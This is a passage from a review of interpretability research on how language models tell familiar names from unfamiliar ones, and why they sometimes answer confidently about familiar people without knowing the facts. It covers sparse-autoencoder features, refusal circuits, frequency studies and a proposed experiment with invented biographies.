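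The same neuron usually responded to misspellings and other variants of a name, which suggests it represents the entity rather than one spelling. But Atlético de Madrid shared a neuron with Madrid, and Helen of Troy shared one with Troy, so some of these neurons may respond to only part of a name. The effects were weaker in the other six models. Because the team tested only popular entities, the study can't show whether rarely mentioned names have such neurons.

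### Finding a feature that many familiar names share

A neuron for Obama marks one person. A general familiarity signal would have to respond to Obama, Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men* alike. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one with sparse autoencoders, which approximate the model's activity at one position, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each a is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. The sum contains more features than x has numbers, but most of their strengths are zero. Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in the approximation and for the number of active features, so it learns to describe each position with only a few features.

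The team collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They tested what Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters could recall about each one, and used the results to label the names as known or unknown. Then they scored every feature at the last token of the name:

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

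A feature active for 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. To find features for unknown names, the team reversed the subtraction. They scored each feature separately on the four types of entity and ranked features by their lowest score, so that a feature for famous basketball players alone would not rank highly. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of randomly chosen tokens.

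In the smaller Gemma model, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. Features in the earliest layers tended to work less well across entity types. The middle layers also had the best features in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A familiarity signal would be useful in these layers because the early layers have already added information to the name and the later attention heads have not yet fetched it.

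The team also tested the leading features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Songs that activated the unknown-entity feature | Songs that activated the known-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

If the features perfectly tracked whether a song had appeared in training, all of the new songs would activate the unknown-entity feature and none would activate the known-entity feature. The differences are in the right direction, but between 24% and 47% of the new songs did not activate the unknown-entity feature. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training text anyway, for example as titles of older songs.

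Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token in ordinary web text. The highest correlation was 0.067, for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B. This suggests that the features do not simply reflect how predictable a token is, as "Jordan" is after "Michael".

However, that feature was active on only 0.6% of tokens, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything measured across all tokens. If it were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens where it was active were nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Predictability may therefore explain part of the signal in Gemma, but it is unlikely to explain the signal in Llama, where the known-entity feature's correlation was 0.003.

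The autoencoder is another source of uncertainty. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Even across nine autoencoders, about 35% of features appeared in only one. A feature labelled "known entity" could therefore partly be a product of one training run, although this is less of a concern because similar features appeared in separately trained autoencoders for Gemma and Llama.

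A single feature may also be too simple an explanation. Brzezinka measured attention in Polish models without using an autoencoder, and found that the difference between familiar and made-up names was spread over many attention heads. This difference was already clear in his smallest model, which gave no fully correct answers about famous athletes.

### What happens when researchers change the signal

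To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined some of them, and almost all of them when the team added the unknown-entity direction to its activity. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in that direction, refusals became much rarer. Adding the known-entity direction had a smaller effect, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and adding the known-entity direction to Llama did not reduce refusals.

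The autoencoders for Gemma were trained on the base model, before the additional training that produces the chat version. The features therefore existed by the end of pretraining, and the later training seems to have linked them to refusal.

The changes were around twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. In one example, the team asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born, and the unmodified model answered Berlin. When the team added a moderate amount of the unknown-entity direction, the model replied that it didn't have the information. When they added more, it began writing about a soccer player called Leo Barnhart. A large enough change can evidently distort the name as well as its familiarity, so these experiments don't show how much the signal matters at its natural strength.

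The features also influence the attention heads that fetch attributes. A Google DeepMind team had earlier studied such heads by tracing how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found two important ones, in layers 18 and 20, that fetched words such as "Clippers" and "NBA" for Kawhi Leonard. Both heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known-entity direction increased it to an unknown one.

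The team compared these effects with those of ten random features. The known-entity feature increased attention significantly more than all ten did in both Gemma models, and significantly more than seven of them did in Llama. The leading unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten did in Gemma 2 2B and all ten did in Llama, but more than only one did in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-ranked unknown-entity feature had a clearer effect.

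If the signal works the same way without intervention, it could affect recall as well as refusal. A model that did not mark a name as familiar would attend to it less, and might then fail to recall a fact it had stored. Ferrando and colleagues did not test this.

### The names between known and unknown

The team's labelling limits what their results can show about familiar names. They labelled a name as known if the model gave at least two right answers about it and unknown if it gave none, and they excluded names with exactly one right answer. They asked about three attributes for each basketball player and six for each film, so a film could count as known even if the model got four of its attributes wrong.

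The team wanted two clearly different groups and acknowledged that some labels would be wrong, because a model can guess an attribute correctly or miss the particular ones in the test. But the rule leaves out many of the names that matter most for the frequency explanation. If a model knew where Marit Oskendahl worked but none of the other attributes in such a test, it would get one answer right and the rule would exclude her from the data.

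The labels also affect which features the search finds. Suppose a feature responds to every name the model has seen often, even if the model can't recall anything about the person or thing named. That feature would be active for some names labelled unknown, which would lower its separation score, so the search could miss it.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched separately for features that signal uncertainty after a complete question. They used an earlier Gemma chat model, left out questions it declined to answer, and compared right answers with wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, the best feature ranked them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to statements that a cause was unknown or that someone's condition had not been disclosed. The model therefore has some information about whether it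 will get a specific question right.

Some wrong answers draw on what a model has stored about a name. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors associated hallucinations. The team tested Llama 3 8B on 12,293 questions and, for each wrong answer, blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted the error as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for right answers. About 16% of the wrong answers met this test.

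They then trained simple classifiers on the activity at the last token of the name. By the same measure as before, the classifiers scored 91% at separating right answers from the other errors, but only 65% at separating right answers from associated hallucinations. It was also harder to train the model to decline when the errors were associated hallucinations. It learned to decline 33% of new examples, compared with 82% when the team trained and tested it on the other errors. On this evidence, the activity at a name mainly reflects whether the model is using stored associations, and is a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

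Associated hallucinations also made up a larger share of wrong answers for popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views: about 1% for the least popular group and 29% for the most popular. But an answer can also depend on an unfamiliar name. If a model guesses that Oskendahl was born in Norway because her name looks Norwegian, blocking attention to the name would change that guess too. Cheang and colleagues' category therefore only approximately matches familiar names with missing facts.

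### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey and colleagues studied how familiarity affects refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which let them trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. They tested each explanation by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

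One prompt used an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Claude completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when the team asked it the question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

In the chat, features related to sport pushed Claude towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate these "can't answer" features, so Claude refuses by default. The "can't answer" features also receive input from "unknown name" features, which seem to activate whenever a name appears unless something suppresses them.

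Features specific to Michael Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. Claude then answers "Basketball". Support for that word comes separately, partly from features linking Jordan to basketball and partly from a general tendency to name a sport when the question asks for one.

Removing the refusal and finding the answer are therefore partly separate processes. If the model stops refusing but fails to find the answer, it still tends to give an answer of the right type, which can be a plausible error.

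The interventions mostly supported this account. When the team strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. Many of the changes also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had identified only part of the mechanism.

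### A wrong paper for a familiar author

The same study includes an error that occurred without any intervention. The team asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Their explanation has four steps:

1. The question arrives in a chat, so the "can't answer" features are on by default.
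2. Karpathy's name activates several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features that Jordan's name had activated, though more weakly.
3. These features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, and Claude begins to answer.
4. Having begun, Claude needs a title and gives a plausible one, using its knowledge that Karpathy works on deep learning.

The team tested the middle steps by inhibiting the known-entity and known-answer features. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough inhibition Claude declined to answer. The fourth step is their interpretation of the answer Claude gave.

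For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Claude replied that it could not confidently name one of his papers. None of the "known answer" features were active, and when the researchers activated them, Claude made up an answer.

The Karpathy example is less extreme than the cases in Anthropic's shorter account, where Claude knows only the name. Claude evidently knew Karpathy's field but failed to name one of his papers correctly. One wrong answer doesn't prove that Claude had stored none of his papers, since it might have named one correctly if the question had been worded differently.

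The example also shows that the label "known answer" is only approximate. Some of these features were active when Claude did not answer correctly, apparently because they responded to the name.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that their features may be a form of self-knowledge, in which the model represents what it can recall. Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious, writing that it is "unclear whether this mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge" beyond telling familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. They say the model may instead be "simply making a plausible guess" about what it is likely to know, based on the entities in the question. The Karpathy error supports this second explanation, since a model with reliable access to its own knowledge should have declined to answer.

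### Frequency as an added explanation

Neither team counted how often the names or the facts appeared in training. Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by what the models could recall. Their new songs came closest to a test of frequency, but only by providing entities that the models should never have seen. Lindsey and colleagues compared famous people with obscure ones. Karpathy's name presumably appears more often than Batson's in Claude's training text.

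The frequency explanation therefore goes beyond these findings. According to this explanation, a model learns to activate the known-entity features for a name because the name appears often in pretraining data, while the attention heads cannot retrieve the correct fact because the data states it too rarely. The circuits show how a model could answer confidently in that situation, but they would work the same way if the name were familiar, or the model lacked the fact, for some other reason.

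When a model's training data is open, researchers can count how often a name appears in it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted names and their variants in the training text of OLMo models. For each of five entity types, it selected the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest. Researchers looking for familiarity features in an OLMo model could label names by such counts instead of by whether the model answers questions about them correctly.

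## Does familiarity arrive before the facts?

Researchers have to measure recognition and recall for the same names to find out whether a model needs fewer exposures to recognise a name than to learn facts about the person. Brzezinka did this in July 2026. His results are the most direct evidence so far that a model can tell famous names from invented ones while getting most of its answers about the famous people wrong.

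### Famous, obscure and invented names

He tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), he chose 42 famous names and 42 real but obscure ones, and made up 42 that sound Polish. For each name, he asked the models to say in one sentence who the person was or what the place was.

His measures of familiarity start from the idea that a model's activity should be concentrated in fewer neurons when it has stored something about a name. He recorded the activity aᵢ of each neuron in a feed-forward layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, and calculated each neuron's share:

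pᵢ = aᵢ² / (a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …).

One measure is the sum of the squares of each neuron's share of the activity. It equals 1 if a single neuron has all the activity, and 1/1,000 if a thousand neurons share it equally. The other is the entropy of the shares, which rises as the activity spreads out. Neither measure needs labelled examples. For comparison, he also trained simple classifiers on the activity at each layer.

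Given a random pair of one famous and one invented athlete, the better of the two measures ranked them correctly 95% of the time in the smallest model and 96% to 98% in the others. The classifiers scored 99% to 100%. Results for cities, writers and musicians were similar.

Brzezinka picked the best layer for each model after seeing the scores, which can make a weak signal look strong. But when he shuffled the labels and picked the best layer again, the two measures rarely scored above about 71%. When he picked the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half, the measures still averaged 93% to 97%.

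Invented names might also stand out because of their spelling. He therefore compared famous athletes with obscure real ones, and the measures ranked 97% to 100% of these pairs correctly. They also separated obscure athletes from invented ones 70% to 82% of the time, although the models presumably knew almost nothing about either group. Spelling may help separate obscure names from invented ones, but it can't explain why famous and obscure real names are so easy to separate.

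### From no correct answers to 19

Each model also answered the question about each athlete five times, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers about the famous ones. Under the strict standard, every answer had to be factually correct. The lenient standard required the right identity and sport and no major invented achievements, but allowed omissions and answers cut off by the length limit. The table shows for how many of the 42 famous athletes each model met each standard.

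| Model size | Famous and invented athletes ranked correctly | All five answers right, strict | All five right, lenient | At least three right, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 95% | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| 4.5 billion | 98% | 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 7 billion | 96% | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| 11 billion | 97% | 19 | 33 | 41 |

Recall improves greatly with model size under every standard, while the familiarity score barely changes. The 7-billion-parameter model is a compressed version of a larger one, which may explain why it does slightly worse than the 4.5-billion model in the last column.

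How far recall lags behind depends on how strictly the answers are graded. The smallest model did not get all five answers fully correct for any athlete, but it got the main facts right at least three times out of five for 19 of them. The strict count of zero therefore understates what the smallest model could recall. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some answers also failed only because the length limit cut them off.

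The same measures were much worse at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes. In the largest model, under the lenient standard for all five answers, the better measure scored 68%. Brzezinka got a slightly higher score, 70%, by using the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. A classifier reached 93% in the same test, but the group with wrong answers had only nine athletes. In the smallest model, when he required three right answers out of five, a classifier scored 58%, less than it scored on shuffled labels.

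This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that wrong answers can draw on stored associations. In Llama 3 8B, activity at the name was about as strong for these errors as for right answers, but about 5% weaker in the middle layers for other errors. If Bielik produces a false title for Lewandowski from stored associations about football, its activity may look much like its activity for a correct answer.

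The familiarity signal also did not lead the models to decline to answer. Their 2,520 answers across all three groups of athletes included only two refusals and one hedge. Both refusals came from the largest model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it did not prevent them. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference in refusals probably comes from how developers trained the two model families to respond, since Bielik's internal activity already differed between the groups of athletes.

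### How far ahead is recognition?

The smallest Bielik model may recognise names less well than the largest, even though familiarity scores are flat across model sizes. Famous and invented names are so easy to tell apart that even a weak signal can score close to 100%, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better. A test on names of intermediate frequency might show familiarity rising with size too.

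There is already some evidence of such a rise. Brzezinka ran the same test on two Gemma 4 models, which are less specialised in Polish. The average score for separating famous from invented names was 83% in the smaller model and 91% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Scores were lowest for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. However, a classifier separating famous from obscure names scored 94% in both models.

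Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, found a clearer rise in the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to tell real names from invented ones using the models' activity at each name's last token. The classifiers ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly in models with over 2 billion parameters, but did worse in the smaller ones. They also counted how often samples of these names appeared in the Pile, the models' training text. The median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, depending on which of the eight types of fact it was used for, and the median invented name no more than twice. This still compares two extremes, so we can't tell from it whether recognition begins at 5 mentions or at 100.

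Brzezinka chose the famous and obscure names by judgement, without counting how often they appear in Bielik's training text. Apparent prominence can be a poor guide to frequency. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.29 between entities' log counts in Wikidata and in Dolma, an open training corpus. Brzezinka's famous names almost certainly appear more often than his obscure ones, but without counts we can't estimate how often a name must appear for the model to recognise it or recall facts about it.

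Model size is also different from exposure to training data. His four models had all finished training, so the results show what a larger model can do but not whether any model learned names before facts. Unequal counts could also explain the pattern, since far more documents name Lewandowski than list his titles.

Li's results for names and dates are consistent with this explanation. He asked models to name entities such as universities and bridges, and asked when such entities were founded or opened. For entities with Wikipedia articles in five or fewer languages, the models answered 30% of the name questions and 26% of the date questions correctly. For those with articles in 16 or more languages, they scored 73% and 47%.

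Li suggests that each extra document about a famous bridge is likely to repeat its name, but that few give its opening year. If so, the gap between the number of times the name and the year appear widens as the bridge becomes more famous. However, the most prominent group contained only 39 questions, and the mix of entities may have affected the scores. Li's name questions also required the model to produce a name, which is harder than recognising one.

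### Choosing the more common country

Chan and colleagues' November 2026 study of entity comparison followed models during training, so it can show the order in which abilities appear. When asked which of two countries was larger, the models first tended to choose the one mentioned more often, and some later learned to choose by actual area.

The team identified these phases by predicting each model's choices from how often each country had appeared so far, which country the question named first, and which was really larger. They then removed one of these predictors at a time. If removing frequency made the predictions much less accurate, frequency was an important influence on the model at that stage.

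They first trained models with 163 million parameters on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, adding different amounts of text that stated the correct comparisons. The influence of frequency peaked at about step 200 and faded by about step 1,000, however much of this text they added. The models' ability to choose by area depended heavily on the amount. It emerged within the first 1,000 steps when comparisons made up 1% of the training text and at about step 2,500 when they made up 0.1%, but it never emerged with 0.01% or none.

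Frequency can help a model guess a country's area, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often. In the OLMo-2 training text, the correlation between the logarithms of a country's mention count and its area was 0.62. When the team selected ordinary text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. This suggests that unequal mention counts cause the phase, although selecting different passages also changed what the text was about.

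The same order appeared in OLMo-2 32B, which was trained without the added comparisons. The test covered nine kinds of comparison, each asked in two directions, such as which country is larger and which is smaller. At the earliest saved copy, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the strongest influence on the model's choices in 15 of the 18 versions. Partial knowledge of the attribute does not fully explain this, because the 15 included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where the more common name is usually the wrong answer. The model began to choose countries by area only after about 400 billion tokens, and OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never did.

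This order does not show that the models marked common names as familiar, because a model that simply assigns higher probability to common words would also favour common country names. The team leaves the search for internal activity that tracks entity frequency to future work.

The task may also make factual knowledge seem to arrive later than it does. A model has to retrieve two countries' areas and compare them to answer correctly, so it could fail even if it has learned both. Here too, ordinary text names a country far more often than it gives the country's area.

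### When exposures are equal

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared two tests of the same fact after the same amount of training. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They trained eight existing models, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences and tested them after every pass through the data.

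In one test, the models had to name the cure. In the other, they had to judge whether a proposed cure, sometimes a wrong one, was correct. All eight models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could reliably produce the right one. At some points, they judged proposed cures well above chance but could name almost none correctly. Both tests relied on the same training sentences, so differences in frequency in the training data can't explain the gap.

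When the team then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce answers collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Judging had also needed fewer exposures. If recognising a name works the same way, it might survive longer between mentions than recall of a fact. Chang and colleagues' work on forgetting left that possibility open.

However, Davidson and colleagues tested recognition of facts, not names. To judge the proposed cure, a model must know that Hoibalbali goes with this particular disease, but it could recognise the name without knowing anything else about it. They also taught the facts to already pretrained models, using repeated sentences that each stated the fact directly. In pretraining text, mentions of a fact are usually further apart and less clear.

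Their results also make the comparison in Bielik harder to interpret. Telling a famous name from an invented one is a choice between two options, while describing an athlete requires a model to produce several correct details. This difference in format may explain some of the gap. A fairer comparison would test names and facts in the same format.

### What researchers have counted so far

No published study appears to have measured how a familiarity signal changes with mention counts while co-occurrence counts stay fixed. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by what models could recall about them, so their labels can't show whether models recognise a name before they can recall facts about it.

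*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* comes closer, because it uses exact counts. It covers 2,000 entities and two OLMo 3 models, whose training text contains 7.4 trillion tokens. The team repeatedly asked each model which of two entities was more popular, then turned its choices into a ranking. This ranking's correlation with the ranking by mention count was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Among the rarest entities, where a threshold for recognition might lie, the correlation was only about 0.3 for both.

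These correlations show that the models' judgements of popularity broadly follow frequency. But the team did not measure familiarity inside the models, and entities mentioned more often probably also had more documents stating facts about them. A model could rank a singer highly because it has learned about her songs, without using a separate signal that her name is familiar.

Researchers could begin to separate these effects with the models in *LMEnt*, which come with an index of entity mentions and co-occurrences. They could compare names that have different mention counts but appear equally often with a given attribute, and test copies of the models saved throughout training. But other facts about those entities would still vary, and a name that almost always appears with the same attribute may be unusual in other ways. To rule these differences out, researchers would need to write the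 training text themselves.

### An experiment with invented people

An experiment could adapt Zucchet and colleagues' invented biographies so that each document names one person once. For each person, a program would randomly choose how many documents name them and how many of those also state their birthplace. Many people would share each first name and each surname, so neither would reveal whether someone appeared in training. The researchers would keep some combinations of first name and surname out of training to use as unfamiliar names.

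The table shows what three explanations predict for people with different counts. The thresholds are invented. Under the last explanation, the familiarity signal has no threshold of its own and reflects only whether the model can recall a fact.

| Documents naming the person | Documents stating the birthplace | One threshold of 100 | 20 for names, 100 for facts | Signal follows recall, which needs 100 |
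|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Neither familiar nor recalled | Familiar, not recalled | Neither familiar nor recalled |
| 500 | 50 | Familiar, not recalled | Familiar, not recalled | Neither familiar nor recalled |
| 500 | 500 | Familiar and recalled | Familiar and recalled | Familiar and recalled |

Testing the model on people with 50 documents of each kind would show whether it needs fewer exposures to recognise a name than to learn a fact. Testing it on people with 500 mentions but only 50 statements of their birthplace would show whether the signal depends on mentions or on recall. A real experiment would use many more combinations, because the researchers would not know in advance where any threshold lay.

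Both tests should offer two options, so that guessing scores 50%. For names, a classifier trained on data about other people would pick which of two names had appeared in the language model's training data. For facts, a second classifier would pick which of two birthplaces belonged to a person. The researchers could also ask the model to produce the birthplace, which would show how much the question format affects the score.

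The documents that omit the birthplace would need careful design, because any link between a person and a particular subject is itself a fact the model could learn. But if the documents contain nothing specific to the person, the model may learn little more than which surname tends to follow which first name, and it may never develop a familiarity signal. Testing both versions would show whether mentions alone are enough to produce that signal or whether the model also needs something to associate with the name.

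A classifier can also detect differences that have no effect on a model's answers. To test the answers themselves, the researchers could train the model to decline questions about some of the unfamiliar names, then ask it for the birthplaces of people whom 500 documents named without giving a birthplace. If it declined for other unfamiliar names but guessed for these people, mentions alone would have been enough to cause hallucinations. Asking the model whether it knows someone would not be a reliable test, because the commercial models Wang and Song tested answered yes for some made-up people.

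The experiment could start with a small model. Chan and colleagues trained each of their 163-million-parameter models in about two hours on four Nvidia H100 processors. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes, with the biographies mixed into ordinary web text, would show whether any difference between the thresholds shrinks as models grow.

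## What besides frequency can leave a familiar name without its facts?

A model can miss a fact that appears many times in its training text. In Liu and colleagues' study, OLMo-7B missed 156 English facts that were frequent enough to pass the cut-off that best predicted its success. Some of these facts might fall below the cut-off if their occurrences were counted more accurately.

### Better counts still leave exceptions

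*LMEnt* provides such counts for 12 models, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, trained only on English Wikipedia. It finds mentions in three ways. Wikipedia's hyperlinks usually mark the first mention of an entity in an article. An entity linker finds other mentions by name, using context to determine whether "Buffalo" means the city or the football team. The third method matches indirect references, such as "the team" or "his hometown", to the entity they stand for.

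The team compared this method with string searches for 1,000 entities, using another language model to judge whether each passage was about the entity. At least 97% of the passages found by the new method were, compared with 84% for searches on the entity's main name and 27% for searches that ignored capitalisation and included every known alias. String counts can therefore greatly exaggerate how often the text mentions an entity.

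With the better counts, the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer predicted the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA better than the count for either alone or Wikipedia page views did. But it did not fully explain what the model learned. The team tested the model every 20,000 steps on facts that had appeared since the previous test. The model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared 1 to 10 times and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

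A model can only forget facts it has learned, and it learns more of the frequent ones, so the forgetting is less surprising than it looks. Even so, some facts that appeared often were forgotten, and some that appeared very rarely were learned.

The timing of facts in training may account for part of this. The model learned the most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, but the most about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000. Overall, it learned the most in the final 20,000 steps, when each step changed its parameters least. If timing matters, the model could be more likely to recall one of two equally frequent facts because they appeared at different stages. The team did not move facts to other points in training, so these results don't show that timing caused the differences.

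How the text refers to an entity may also matter. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, those the model got right had more often appeared with both entities named explicitly, for example as "Donald Trump" rather than "he" or "the 47th president". The difference was smaller for facts that appeared 10 to 1,000 times. There was no difference for the rarest facts, because their passages always named both entities.

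This pattern makes sense if a model has to link "she" to Marit Oskendahl before it can learn anything about her from "She was born in Bergen". A biography that names her once and then uses pronouns might be counted as a full exposure but teach the model less than a full exposure would. The evidence is only a correlation, and the team suggests testing this explanation by replacing pronouns with names in the training text.

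### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has stored the right one. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023, using facts that the model got right in one wording and wrong in another. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But when asked a question about his professional field, it replied that the biographical information didn't make this clear.

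To see where recall failed, they converted the model's activity at each layer into token scores, as Geva and colleagues had done. They then found the layer at which the right answer most often ranked first. On average across types of fact, it ranked first there in 78% of successful attempts and 31% of failed ones. In most failures, then, the model never clearly retrieved the answer. In some of the remaining failures, the answer appeared in the middle layers, but later layers suppressed it.

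Popularity had little to do with these failures. In a sample of 200, the kind of error (a wrong entity, an expression of uncertainty or something irrelevant) was unrelated to how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, and less popular subjects had only slightly more failures. However, a fact counted as known after one correct answer, so some "known" facts may have been lucky guesses.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026) uses a stricter test on 13 newer models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the team gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. The fact counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the article, two in each direction, and got each one right in most of its attempts.

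By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third. When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, but at most 20% of those that had failed the storage test. Reasoning therefore seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has stored.

In Gemini 3 Pro, rarity harmed the recall of facts much more than their storage. The model had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed fifth and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed fifth.

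That may not hold for smaller models or more obscure facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. Facts on Wikipedia are fairly prominent, so the results are weak evidence about a birthplace that appears only on a few university web pages. The team tried to exclude answers that a model could guess, but 100 words about a person still narrow the possibilities.

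The same study ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in overall performance between its two wordings. This is compatible with the Isaac Barrow example, because a model that gets some facts right only in the first wording and a similar number right only in the second will perform about equally well on both.

### When the first token is the obstacle

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller cue than a passage from Wikipedia. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue from there. They tested 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, mainly on questions whose answers had at least two tokens, so that the cue did not give away the whole answer. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three sets of English questions. Starting with a random token instead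 made the models less accurate.

A correct answer after a cue doesn't prove that the model had stored it, since "Ber" makes "Bergen" easy to guess for anyone who suspects that a person is Norwegian. The team therefore compared the correct start with a wrong one for the same type of answer that was about equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct start more confidently. Most of the errors that the cue corrected also disappeared in at least some attempts when the models reasoned first. These results suggest that many of the answers were stored, though some were probably guessed.

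Without the cue, the models rarely produced the right start. Trying different first letters helped little, because the models still favoured the beginning of their own wrong answer.

In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), about 40% to 70% of the entities that models gave as wrong answers were more popular than the right answer. This figure is hard to interpret, because models mostly fail when the right answer is obscure, and then almost any guess will be more popular. It is more telling that 20% to 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the entity in the question more often than the right answer did. If these more frequent pairings interfere with recall, a fact stated in 100 documents should be harder to recall when a wrong answer appears beside the name in 1,000.

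### The same fact in the other direction

The footballer Diego Maradona has a brother named Raul. In an example from *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, OLMo-2 13B accepted that Diego has a sibling named Raul but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Both statements involve the same two names, so how often those names appear together can't explain why the model accepted only one.

The team looked for this asymmetry in thousands of facts, using name counts from the Dolma corpus. The table shows how often OLMo-2 32B correctly said yes when asked whether two people were married. In each pair, one name appeared more than 100,000 times.

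| Count for the rarer name | More common name first | Rarer name first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

When both names appeared more than 100,000 times, the order made no significant difference. Siblings showed a similar but smaller effect. For bordering places, the effect was weak and often not significant.

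The team's explanation is that common names tend to be the subjects of sentences and so come first, which gives a model more training in predicting the rare name from the common one than the reverse. They did not check this by counting the order of names in the corpus. Also, every statement in the test was true, so a model that was more likely to say yes after a famous name would have produced the same pattern.

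If the explanation is right, direction should seldom cause errors in questions that begin with a very common name. It is a more likely cause when a person is only moderately well known and most facts about them appear in text about someone more famous.

The direction of a question also affects recall when the model must produce the answer itself. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* calls a question direct if it follows the order of the Wikipedia text and reverse if it asks for the entity that came first. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and reasoning reduced the gap to about two points. When the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. The models had apparently stored the connection but had trouble using it in reverse without a list of options.

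### Learning to answer as well as to repeat

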